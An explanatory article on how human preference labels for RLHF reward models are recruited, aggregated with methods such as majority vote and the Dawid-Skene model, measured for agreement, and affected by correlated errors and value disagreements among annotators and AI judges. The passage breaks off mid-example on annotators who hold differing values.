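# Label aggregation and reviewer hierarchies in preference data: whose judgements reach the reward signal

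## How does a person's choice between two answers become a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A developer shows people, called annotators, two or more answers that a language model gave to the same request and asks which is better. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels. The reward model can give any answer a score, called the reward, even if no annotator has seen that answer. The developer can therefore train the language model on thousands of new requests, making high-scoring answers more likely.

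The method uses people's choices between answers because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard recipe in three stages: the developer trains the language model to imitate worked examples, fits a reward model to annotators' comparisons, and then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. Companies usually repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the newest model's answers each time.

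### Human labels in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have an AI judge score each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods. Some developers collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model and takes only the prompts, not the labels, from an older human preference dataset. Human or machine labels still shaped that reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training an AI judge also takes preference annotations.

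In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much written criteria miss, using 317 million real-world judgements such as readers' votes, editors' picks and journal-style acceptances. They compared how well the outcomes were predicted by checkable programs, by programs plus written rubrics, and by a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, people could put at least 85% of the shared preference into words. In creative writing and peer review the share was lower, in some cases not much above 60%. None of these judgements came from paid annotators, so the percentages are only a rough guide to annotated preference data, but they suggest that rubrics would miss the most in creative writing and peer review.

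Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists despite having the strongest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy documents, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its data workers. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

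### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "My father is dying and hasn't asked how long he has. Should I tell him?" Answer A urges the user to tell him, and Answer B advises waiting until he asks. How a person's choice between them affects the reward signal depends on a series of decisions, most of which companies no longer publish. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families. It found a detailed account of the annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, but nothing further on how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. The steps below therefore rely on 2022 accounts and on HelpSteer3, the open dataset that Wang and colleagues built at NVIDIA.

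The first step is recruiting the people whose choices will be collected. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. Candidates judged material that the researchers had already judged, and the researchers set soft cutoffs at 75% agreement with their own sensitive-content flags and rankings, so candidates who disagreed with them were less likely to become labellers. Anthropic's early project, by Chalkidis's account, applied no agreement test and picked the most prolific workers from a pool of qualified Americans, which favours people with more time to work. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and asked for a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code.

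The instructions given to annotators can also affect which answer they choose. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For a request such as a plan to lose ten kilos in a month, this change in priorities could reverse the label even if the annotator's own opinion stayed the same. The researchers also answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledged that the model was aligned to their preferences as well as the annotators'. One instruction seems to have affected how the finished model answered simple questions. The researchers had asked annotators to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged.

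The options on the labelling screen also affect the reward signal. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, with ties allowed. HelpSteer3's annotators chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie, so an undecided annotator had to favour one answer or reject both. Annotators from one vendor mostly gave strong preferences, while those from another mostly chose grades near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors' training caused the difference, though the second vendor may have had easier prompts. When a project averages the grades, an annotator who gives strong preferences affects the result more than a cautious one.

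When a comparison has several labels, aggregation combines them into one. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by a single annotator because of cost, so one person would have decided the label for the question about the dying father. HelpSteer3 used three to five annotators per pair, kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose three annotators prefer answer B, with strengths 2, 2 and 1, and two prefer answer A with strength 2. HelpSteer3 would keep the three votes for B, drop the two for A, and round the average of 1.67 to record "B is better" at strength 2. Other projects take a majority vote or fit a Dawid-Skene model, which jointly estimates the hidden true labels and each annotator's error rates.

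A reviewer may also check the annotator's work, and some projects have several layers of reviewers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. Most looked over a sample of labels by hand as a "sniff test", and some checked labels against gold questions, whose answers the project had fixed in advance. Both checks compare the annotator's judgement with somebody else's. If the question about the father became a gold question, every annotator who chose the other answer would lose marks.

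Filtering removes comparisons that still look wrong. HelpSteer3 dropped a pair if even the three closest labels were more than two points apart, or if any annotator had called both answers invalid. Pairs whose labels averaged out to zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used to train the reward model. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's 2022 project used only comparisons where the annotator had expressed more than the weakest available preference. A manager can also remove all of one annotator's work.

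### From labels to scores

What survives reaches the reward model as pairs, a chosen answer and a rejected one, usually without the strength of the preference. The standard link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Lambert derives the formula by assuming that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that A wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of the answer's score gives the expression above.

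If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters.

To train the reward model, the developer penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the annotator actually made. In the example, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. Training adjusts the model to bring the average penalty down across the whole dataset. (An InstructGPT annotator who ranked nine answers produced 36 pairs, against six pairs for a ranking of four, so the researchers divided the penalty by the number of pairs.)

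The formula has no term for the annotator, so a label from a careful specialist counts the same as one from someone at the end of a long shift, unless an earlier step has weighted them. The model also learns from a label that won its vote 3–2 as if it had won 5–0.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned only the preferences of the annotators they were trained on. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not seen, and 72.4% of those made by the groups they had. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people outside the pool.

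In the last step, the language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Annotators take no part in this step, but the developer still decides how strong the penalty is and whose prompts to use. OpenAI's prompts came from customers on a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

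### Measuring agreement

Managers of annotation projects usually judge their labels by how often annotators agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed share of agreement is p_o. The share expected by chance, p_e, is what would result if both annotators kept their habits, choosing A as often as they do now, but paid no attention to the item. Suppose Ruth and Omar both judge the same 100 pairs:

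| | Omar chose A | Omar chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ruth chose B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 75 of the 100 pairs, so p_o is 0.75. By chance they would both choose A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and both choose B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so p_e is 0.51. Kappa is 0.24/0.49, or about 0.49, which means they reached roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ignoring ties, and assuming each answer in a pair wins about equally often, that gives a kappa of about 0.45.

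Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. Quadratic-weighted kappa, used for graded labels, penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to +3, the penalty is 36 when two annotators each call a different answer "much better", and 4 when they each call a different answer "slightly better". Oddly for preference data, the penalty is also 4 for labels of +1 and +3, even though those annotators agree on which answer is better.

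Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with different kinds of scale, and with data in which annotators labelled different items. It therefore suits a pool of thousands of annotators in which few people judge the same pair.

HelpSteer3 reports a very high weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying labels and of pairs with large disagreements. The figure therefore partly measures how much disagreement they removed. Even without such removals, a high kappa would not show that annotators understood the task, because they can agree while misreading it in the same way. Harvey and colleagues add that there is no accepted threshold for "good" agreement, and that agreement may not be meaningful at all for preference tasks.

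### Three reasons for a split

A low kappa does not show why annotators disagreed. The simplest cause is a careless mistake. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, one answer gives Canberra and the other Sydney, and a tired annotator clicks on Sydney. If shown the pair again, the annotator would correct the label.

When a request is unclear, annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. If the prompt is "Tell me about Mercury" and one answer describes the planet while the other describes the metal, each annotator picks the better answer to the question as they understood it. The user could resolve the disagreement by saying which Mercury they meant. InstructGPT's contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

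The question about the dying father is different again. Two annotators may read both answers carefully, accept all the same facts, and still choose opposite answers next month, because one puts candour first and the other puts the father's peace of mind first. This is a difference in values, and the pair is a contested item. (There are also labels with no real preference behind them, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues.)

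Differing opinions, low confidence and poor work can all produce the same 3–2 vote in the dataset. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked annotators' reading with a mouse-based interface, calls it a difficult question which of these explains a given disagreement. Annotation errors probably explain only a minority. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

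The cause of a disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Retraining annotators helps with slips, and clarifying the guideline or dropping the item resolves the Mercury case. Harvey and colleagues also list better instructions as a possible remedy for disagreements that depend on annotators' beliefs and values. For the question about the father, those instructions would tell annotators which answer to favour. Kappa would rise, but whoever wrote the guideline would have decided the matter for everyone. Managers often don't ask what caused a disagreement. Harvey and colleagues describe research in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying for it.

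## How can unreliable annotators be combined when nobody knows the right answer?

Statisticians designed most methods of combining labels for questions like the Canberra one, where there is a right answer, annotators sometimes miss it, and nobody running the project knows it. Applying these methods to preference labels means assuming that one answer in each pair really is better.

### Majority vote

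The simplest method is to choose the label with the most votes. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why this can work. His jury theorem states that if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. Today's panels of AI judges rely on the same reasoning, as Kohli notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

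Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%.

Voting lowers accuracy when annotators are worse than chance. If three annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. The theorem also requires independence, meaning that one annotator's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. And it requires each item to have a right answer, which a contested item lacks.

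### Giving votes different weights

Majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009) point out in *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts* that several novices who make the same mistake will outvote a single expert. If the annotators' reliabilities were known, probability theory would determine how much each vote should count.

Suppose one annotator with a reliability of 0.9 prefers answer A, and two with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer answer B. Before the vote, both answers are equally likely to be better. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although A lost the vote 2–1.

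Independent probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the same calculation can be done as a weighted vote. An annotator with reliability p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

The annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and the two with a reliability of 0.6 have 0.41 each. The first annotator's answer, A, therefore leads by 1.39, giving it odds of four to one. It would take six annotators with a reliability of 0.6 to outvote the first. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. An annotator with a reliability below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer.

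However, a single reliability figure does not show bias. An annotator who leans towards whichever answer appears first might be right 95% of the time when the first answer is better but only 60% of the time when the second is. This annotator's vote for the first answer has a weight of log(0.95/0.40) = 0.87, while a vote for the second has a weight of log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48, because the annotator rarely chooses the second answer when the first is better. A confusion matrix records such biases, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each label. Each cell holds the probability that the annotator gives that label when that answer is true.

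Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which annotator bias and base rates make the majority label probably wrong. Only 20% of items belong to category 1. Two annotators assign an item to category 1, but they also assign 40% and 30% of true category 2 items to it, respectively. A third annotator, who correctly labels 90% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items, chooses category 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the majority is right is 0.11.

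### The Dawid-Skene model

These calculations require the annotators' error rates. A project could measure them with gold questions, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate them without any known answers. They were working on a clinical problem in which several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things, and often nobody can establish the true response.

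How often annotators agree with each other can reveal who is more accurate. Suppose Ines, Karl and Mei each judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 45 pairs, Ines is the odd one out on 13, and Karl and Mei are on 21 each. Ines therefore agrees with Karl on 66 pairs and with Mei on 66, while Karl and Mei agree on only 58. If the three err independently and are all better than chance, Ines must be the most accurate, because accurate annotators agree more often with everyone.

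The Dawid-Skene model turns this idea into a formula. It has two sets of unknowns: π_k, the share of items whose true answer is k, and θ_j(k, l), the probability that annotator j gives label l when the true answer is k. The θ values for one annotator make up that annotator's confusion matrix. If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, the probability of all the labels together is

L = Π_i [ Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij) ]

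For one item, the part in brackets is a sum over the possible true answers. Each term is that answer's share multiplied by the probability that each annotator would give the label they actually gave. Multiplying these sums across items gives the likelihood, L. The best estimates of π and θ are the values that maximize L.

Finding them would be easy if the true answers were known, because one could simply count each annotator's errors. It would also be easy to find the true answers if the error rates were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

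1. Guess each item's true answer, for instance by taking the majority's choice.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each label for each true answer. This gives the confusion matrices and the shares π. An item that is 70% likely to be an A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B.
3. Use the new matrices and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item.
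4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round of expectation-maximisation (EM) raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but EM can settle on a local maximum rather than the best solution overall. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" method.

To run the algorithm on the 100 pairs, suppose for simplicity that each annotator has a single reliability and that A and B are equally often the better answer. Scoring everyone against the majority gives Ines a reliability of 0.87, and Karl and Mei 0.79 each. This understates Ines's reliability and overstates the others', because Ines is marked wrong whenever Karl and Mei make the same mistake. With these figures, the first recalculation gives the majority answer a 68% probability of being right on the 13 pairs where Ines disagrees with both Karl and Mei. That probability falls with each round. The estimates settle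 at 0.9 for Ines and 0.7 for Karl and Mei, which gives Ines's answer a 62% probability of being right on those 13 pairs.

If these estimates are correct, majority vote would be right about 86.8% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. But Ines's weight of 2.20 exceeds Karl's and Mei's combined weight of 1.69, so Ines decides every pair. Karl's and Mei's labels help estimate Ines's accuracy but have no further effect on the result.

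The labels would be just as probable if Ines were right 10% of the time, Karl and Mei were right 30% of the time, and every inferred answer were reversed. The model can rule this out only by assuming that annotators are generally better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators give wrong answers on purpose.

### Anaesthetists, dentists and word meanings

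In the original paper's data, five anaesthetists graded 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven labels. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed the data with their software package, rater.

They estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. All five anaesthetists appeared fairly accurate, and when they made mistakes they were usually one grade out. The one who graded each form three times put true category 1 patients in category 1 with a probability of 0.86, and in category 2 with a probability of 0.10. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the category. One exception was patient 3, who had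 a 0.60 probability of being in category 2 and 0.40 of being in category 1. The data contain no independent measure of the patients' health, so we cannot confirm from them that these categories were right.

Pullin and colleagues did not use EM for their main analysis because its estimates tend to be overconfident. If an annotator never makes a certain mistake in a small sample, EM can estimate the probability of that mistake as zero. Their Bayesian version starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right about 60% of the time, which counts for roughly as much as eight extra labels. It then averages over many plausible error rates, whereas EM keeps only the best-fitting ones.

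They also analysed the judgements of five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of teeth. The Dawid-Skene model found that the first four were very good at recognising healthy teeth but missed much of the decay, while the fifth was much better at finding decay than at recognising healthy teeth. The fifth dentist alone reported decay on 789 teeth, so a count of disagreements would make this dentist look like the worst of the five. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between missing decay and reporting it in a healthy tooth, which are different kinds of error for a patient.

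Passonneau and Carpenter tried the model on a larger and less expert group. They asked 228 online workers to choose the dictionary sense of a word in each sentence, covering 45 words with about 1,000 sentences per word, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. For 20 of the words, trained students had earlier reached a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave one sense a probability above 0.99 in at least 80% of sentences. Each final label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for the students' labels, most of which came from a single person. The probabilities are probably too high, since they assume that the workers labelling a sentence made errors independently, but the study shows that low agreement between individuals doesn't necessarily make the combined labels poor.

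### What later models add

In the Dawid-Skene model, an annotator's error rate is the same for easy and hard items. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each annotator an ability and each item an easiness, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) explains. The probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness)). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers the annotator's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one. *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing* (2022) judges GLAD's results on real data unsatisfactory, because actual errors rarely follow this formula.

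Raykar and colleagues also used an item's content to estimate its label. Their method trains a classifier while estimating the annotators' error rates. In step 3 of the EM algorithm, the classifier's prediction for the item replaces the overall share π, so a label that fits the pattern of similar items becomes more credible. They tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, each with a biopsy result. Five simulated radiologists, two experts and three novices, labelled the regions.

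They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant region above a random benign one. Training on majority votes gave an AUC of 0.882, their method 0.913, and training on the biopsy results 0.915. With four real radiologists reading breast scans, the AUCs were 0.828, 0.879 and 0.909, in the same order. A reward model could take the classifier's place, but the risk is that its predictions would then affect which of its own training labels are trusted.

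MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, targets annotators who click without reading. It assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise on each item, and estimates how often each annotator does each. Dawid-Skene can also remove the influence of such annotators, as Passonneau and Carpenter show. If someone chooses A 90% of the time whether the true label is A or B, the two rows of their confusion matrix are identical, and their vote has no effect on the estimated label.

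Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues also published in 2013, is the closest relative of a reward model. It adds to the Bradley-Terry formula the term for the annotator that the standard version lacks. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, annotator j chooses A with probability

η_j × P + (1 − η_j) × (1 − P)

where η_j is annotator j's reliability. In the earlier example, a score gap of 1 gave A a 73% chance of winning. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 would choose A about 68% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 would choose A half the time whatever the scores. Training on this formula lets reliable annotators' labels move the scores more.

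Many annotators label too few items for a model to estimate a whole confusion matrix for each of them. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene that treats annotators as members of one population and pulls the estimates for people with few labels towards the group's average. Other researchers found that it generally predicted labels better than the original.

### Comparisons with majority vote

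None of these refinements reliably beats a simple count. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) compared several methods on graded judgements. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene with EM |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 1.605 | 1.517 |
| Ages | 0.730 | 0.852 |
| Web search results | 0.930 | 0.539 |

Compared with majority vote, Dawid-Skene cut the error on web search results by 42% but increased it on ages by 17%. The paper's own two methods did better than Dawid-Skene on web search, but each did worse than majority vote on one of the other tasks. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) also found that no method in the literature was consistently best.

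Researchers understand fairly well why the results vary so much. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) contrasts two situations. When a few experts work among many spammers, the spammers outvote the experts under majority vote, but Dawid-Skene identifies the experts. When each annotator is expert in only one type of item, Dawid-Skene can give most of the weight to specialists in one type and then mislabel the other. Majority vote is safer here because it relies on fewer assumptions about how people err.

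*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, 2019) found that existing aggregation methods beat simple baselines only when items had three labels or fewer, or when many annotators were unreliable. When items had five or more labels and most annotators were good, most of the methods did worse than majority vote. A project that screens its annotators carefully and collects five labels per pair therefore has little to gain from these methods. But Dawid-Skene also needs several annotators to label the same items, so it is of little use when most comparisons have a single label, as InstructGPT's did.

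### From crowds to preference training

These methods came late to reward modelling. One obstacle, according to *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), is that public preference datasets typically don't have both several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. The paper therefore used simulated annotators.

One method weights votes without running EM. It records each annotator's choices as +1 or −1 and calculates the covariance between each pair of annotators, which measures how strongly their choices vary together. If errors are independent, two good annotators' choices covary more than two poor ones' do, so the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each annotator a weight. The weighted sum of votes decides the label.

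Chhan and colleagues created 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 simulated annotators, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually lowering the error rate by up to 4 percentage points. Its advantage grew with the spread in the annotators' error rates. The researchers then used the labels to train simulated robots to walk or run. For a crowd chosen because weighting improved its labels by about 4 points, robots trained on the weighted labels earned more reward on all three tasks than those trained on majority-vote labels. Weighting generally had little effect on the robots' reward when it had little effect on the crowd's labels.

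In another experiment, 11 simulated annotators wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a threshold of roughly zero separated the two groups' weights. The minority could therefore be identified without group labels, which could help a developer train a separate reward model for each group. When the annotators' choices are combined into a single label, though, a negative weight turns an annotator's choice into a vote for the opposite option.

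The simulations in which weighting looked promising generated preferences from known reward functions and assumed that everyone labels every pair. In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues used real human labels and language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They applied Dawid-Skene to MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and to 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3. The model allowed three true answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie). An annotator's reliability was the probability that the annotator would label correctly, averaged over the three true answers.

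Huang and colleagues used the estimates to label each comparison with its most probable answer, and they dropped every comparison that the model classed as a tie. They also used the estimates to give comparisons more weight in training when reliable annotators agreed. With their standard scaling, an evenly split comparison counts a little over half as much as a unanimous one. They trained the language models directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, mainly using direct preference optimisation (DPO) but also trying two variants, SimPO and IPO.

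For the Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on MultiPref, they reported these win rates against a reference model's answers. AlpacaEval's figures include a correction for length, because longer answers tend to win:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with an unweighted vote | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Agreement weighting only | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.48% | 45.40% |
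| Both | 38.30% | 46.60% |

The Dawid-Skene labels account for most of the improvement. Results for other combinations of model and method ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of 20 points on Arena-Hard. The 20-point gain was for a SimPO run that had gone badly wrong without the method.

It is less clear that the gains came from estimating which annotators were reliable. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% under the unweighted vote to 29% under Dawid-Skene on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Ties were excluded from training, so the new method left 1,753 fewer comparisons to train on in MultiPref and 2,388 fewer in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues found that removing the comparisons annotators felt least confident about helped less. But they didn't compare their method with a majority vote that dropped an equal number of close results, which would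 have shown whether the reliability estimates mattered.

HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt, because it has no annotator identities. The researchers treated all the first-listed labels as one annotator's work, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between the positions, so the estimates may have captured something real, but a "reliability" of 0.48 or 0.70 there does not describe any person. The method still improved most results on that dataset. Even on MultiPref, where the identities are real, the researchers traced most of the very low scores to annotators who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. Dismissing annotators based on such scores would partly punish people for having labelled few items.

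### When annotators make the same mistakes

All of the weights above assume that annotators make their errors independently. Suppose Mei had copied Karl's answers. The two would agree on all 100 pairs, and each would agree with Ines on 66. Dawid-Skene cannot distinguish agreement due to copying from agreement due to accuracy, so it would estimate that Karl and Mei are always right and that Ines is right 66% of the time. In fact, Ines is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%.

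Annotators can make the same errors without copying each other. They may share a misleading instruction, a gap in their knowledge or a bias towards long, confident answers. Recruiting only people who agree with the researchers' own labels probably also makes annotators' errors more alike.

Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of annotators and ρ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of annotators would provide no more information than four independent ones.

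The best recent evidence comes from panels of AI judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In two of the datasets (MNLI and SNLI), the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in AlphaNLI they chose the likelier of two explanations. RewardBench asked which of two answers to a prompt was better. The last column of the table shows how often a majority would have been right if the judges had kept their error rates but erred independently:

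| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Together, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. On MNLI, all nine were wrong about 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Dawid-Skene barely helped, and on MNLI it was slightly worse than a simple vote count. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy did no better.

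For the first three datasets, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, since the judges' effective number of votes was only 2.7 on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, whose answers are fixed. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the first three datasets. He drew each person's label at random from the 100, so the estimate reflects only how much more some items divide people than others. Real annotators with the same training could share more errors.

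Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a lower error correlation, about 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The three strong models came from different companies, so using several suppliers did not ensure independent judgements.

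More independence does not always mean more accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, better than the six leading models together but worse than the 93.3% of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favourable case from online shopping data. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

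Some methods try to account for the overlap in judges' errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes the dependence between judges in the statistical model. Kohli tried weights that discount judges with similar errors. On RewardBench, the weights closed about a fifth of the gap between the actual result and the result expected if judges erred independently, but on AlphaNLI they did worse than majority vote. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule depends on which judges fail together. They used a program to select a rule for each of eight fact-checking datasets, based on 100 human-labelled examples per dataset, and it selected majority vote for all eight.

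A method that uses only the votes cannot detect a mistake that every voter makes. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend checking a panel against a small set of trusted labels before relying on its agreement. The same check would work for human annotators, but the reliability estimates would then depend on whoever supplied the trusted labels.

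## What do these models do when annotators differ in values?

When annotators hold different values, the Dawid-Skene model still estimates a reliability for each of them, but that estimate partly measures how often they agree with the largest group.

### Two camps of careful annotators

Suppose ten annotators judge the same 1,000 pairs. In cases like the dying father's, six put candour first and four put peace of mind first. The two camps prefer the same answer on 700 pairs and opposite answers on the other 300, which are the contested items. Each annotator accidentally clicks the wrong answer 5% of the time.

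For simplicity, give each annotator a single reliability and assume that A and B are equally often the better answer. The EM algorithm starts from the majority's choices, which on contested items are usually the larger camp's. Within a few rounds it treats the larger camp's answers as true throughout, so members of that camp score 0.95. Members of the smaller camp match the supposed truth 95% of the time on the 700 shared pairs, but on the contested items they match it only when they slip:

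0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

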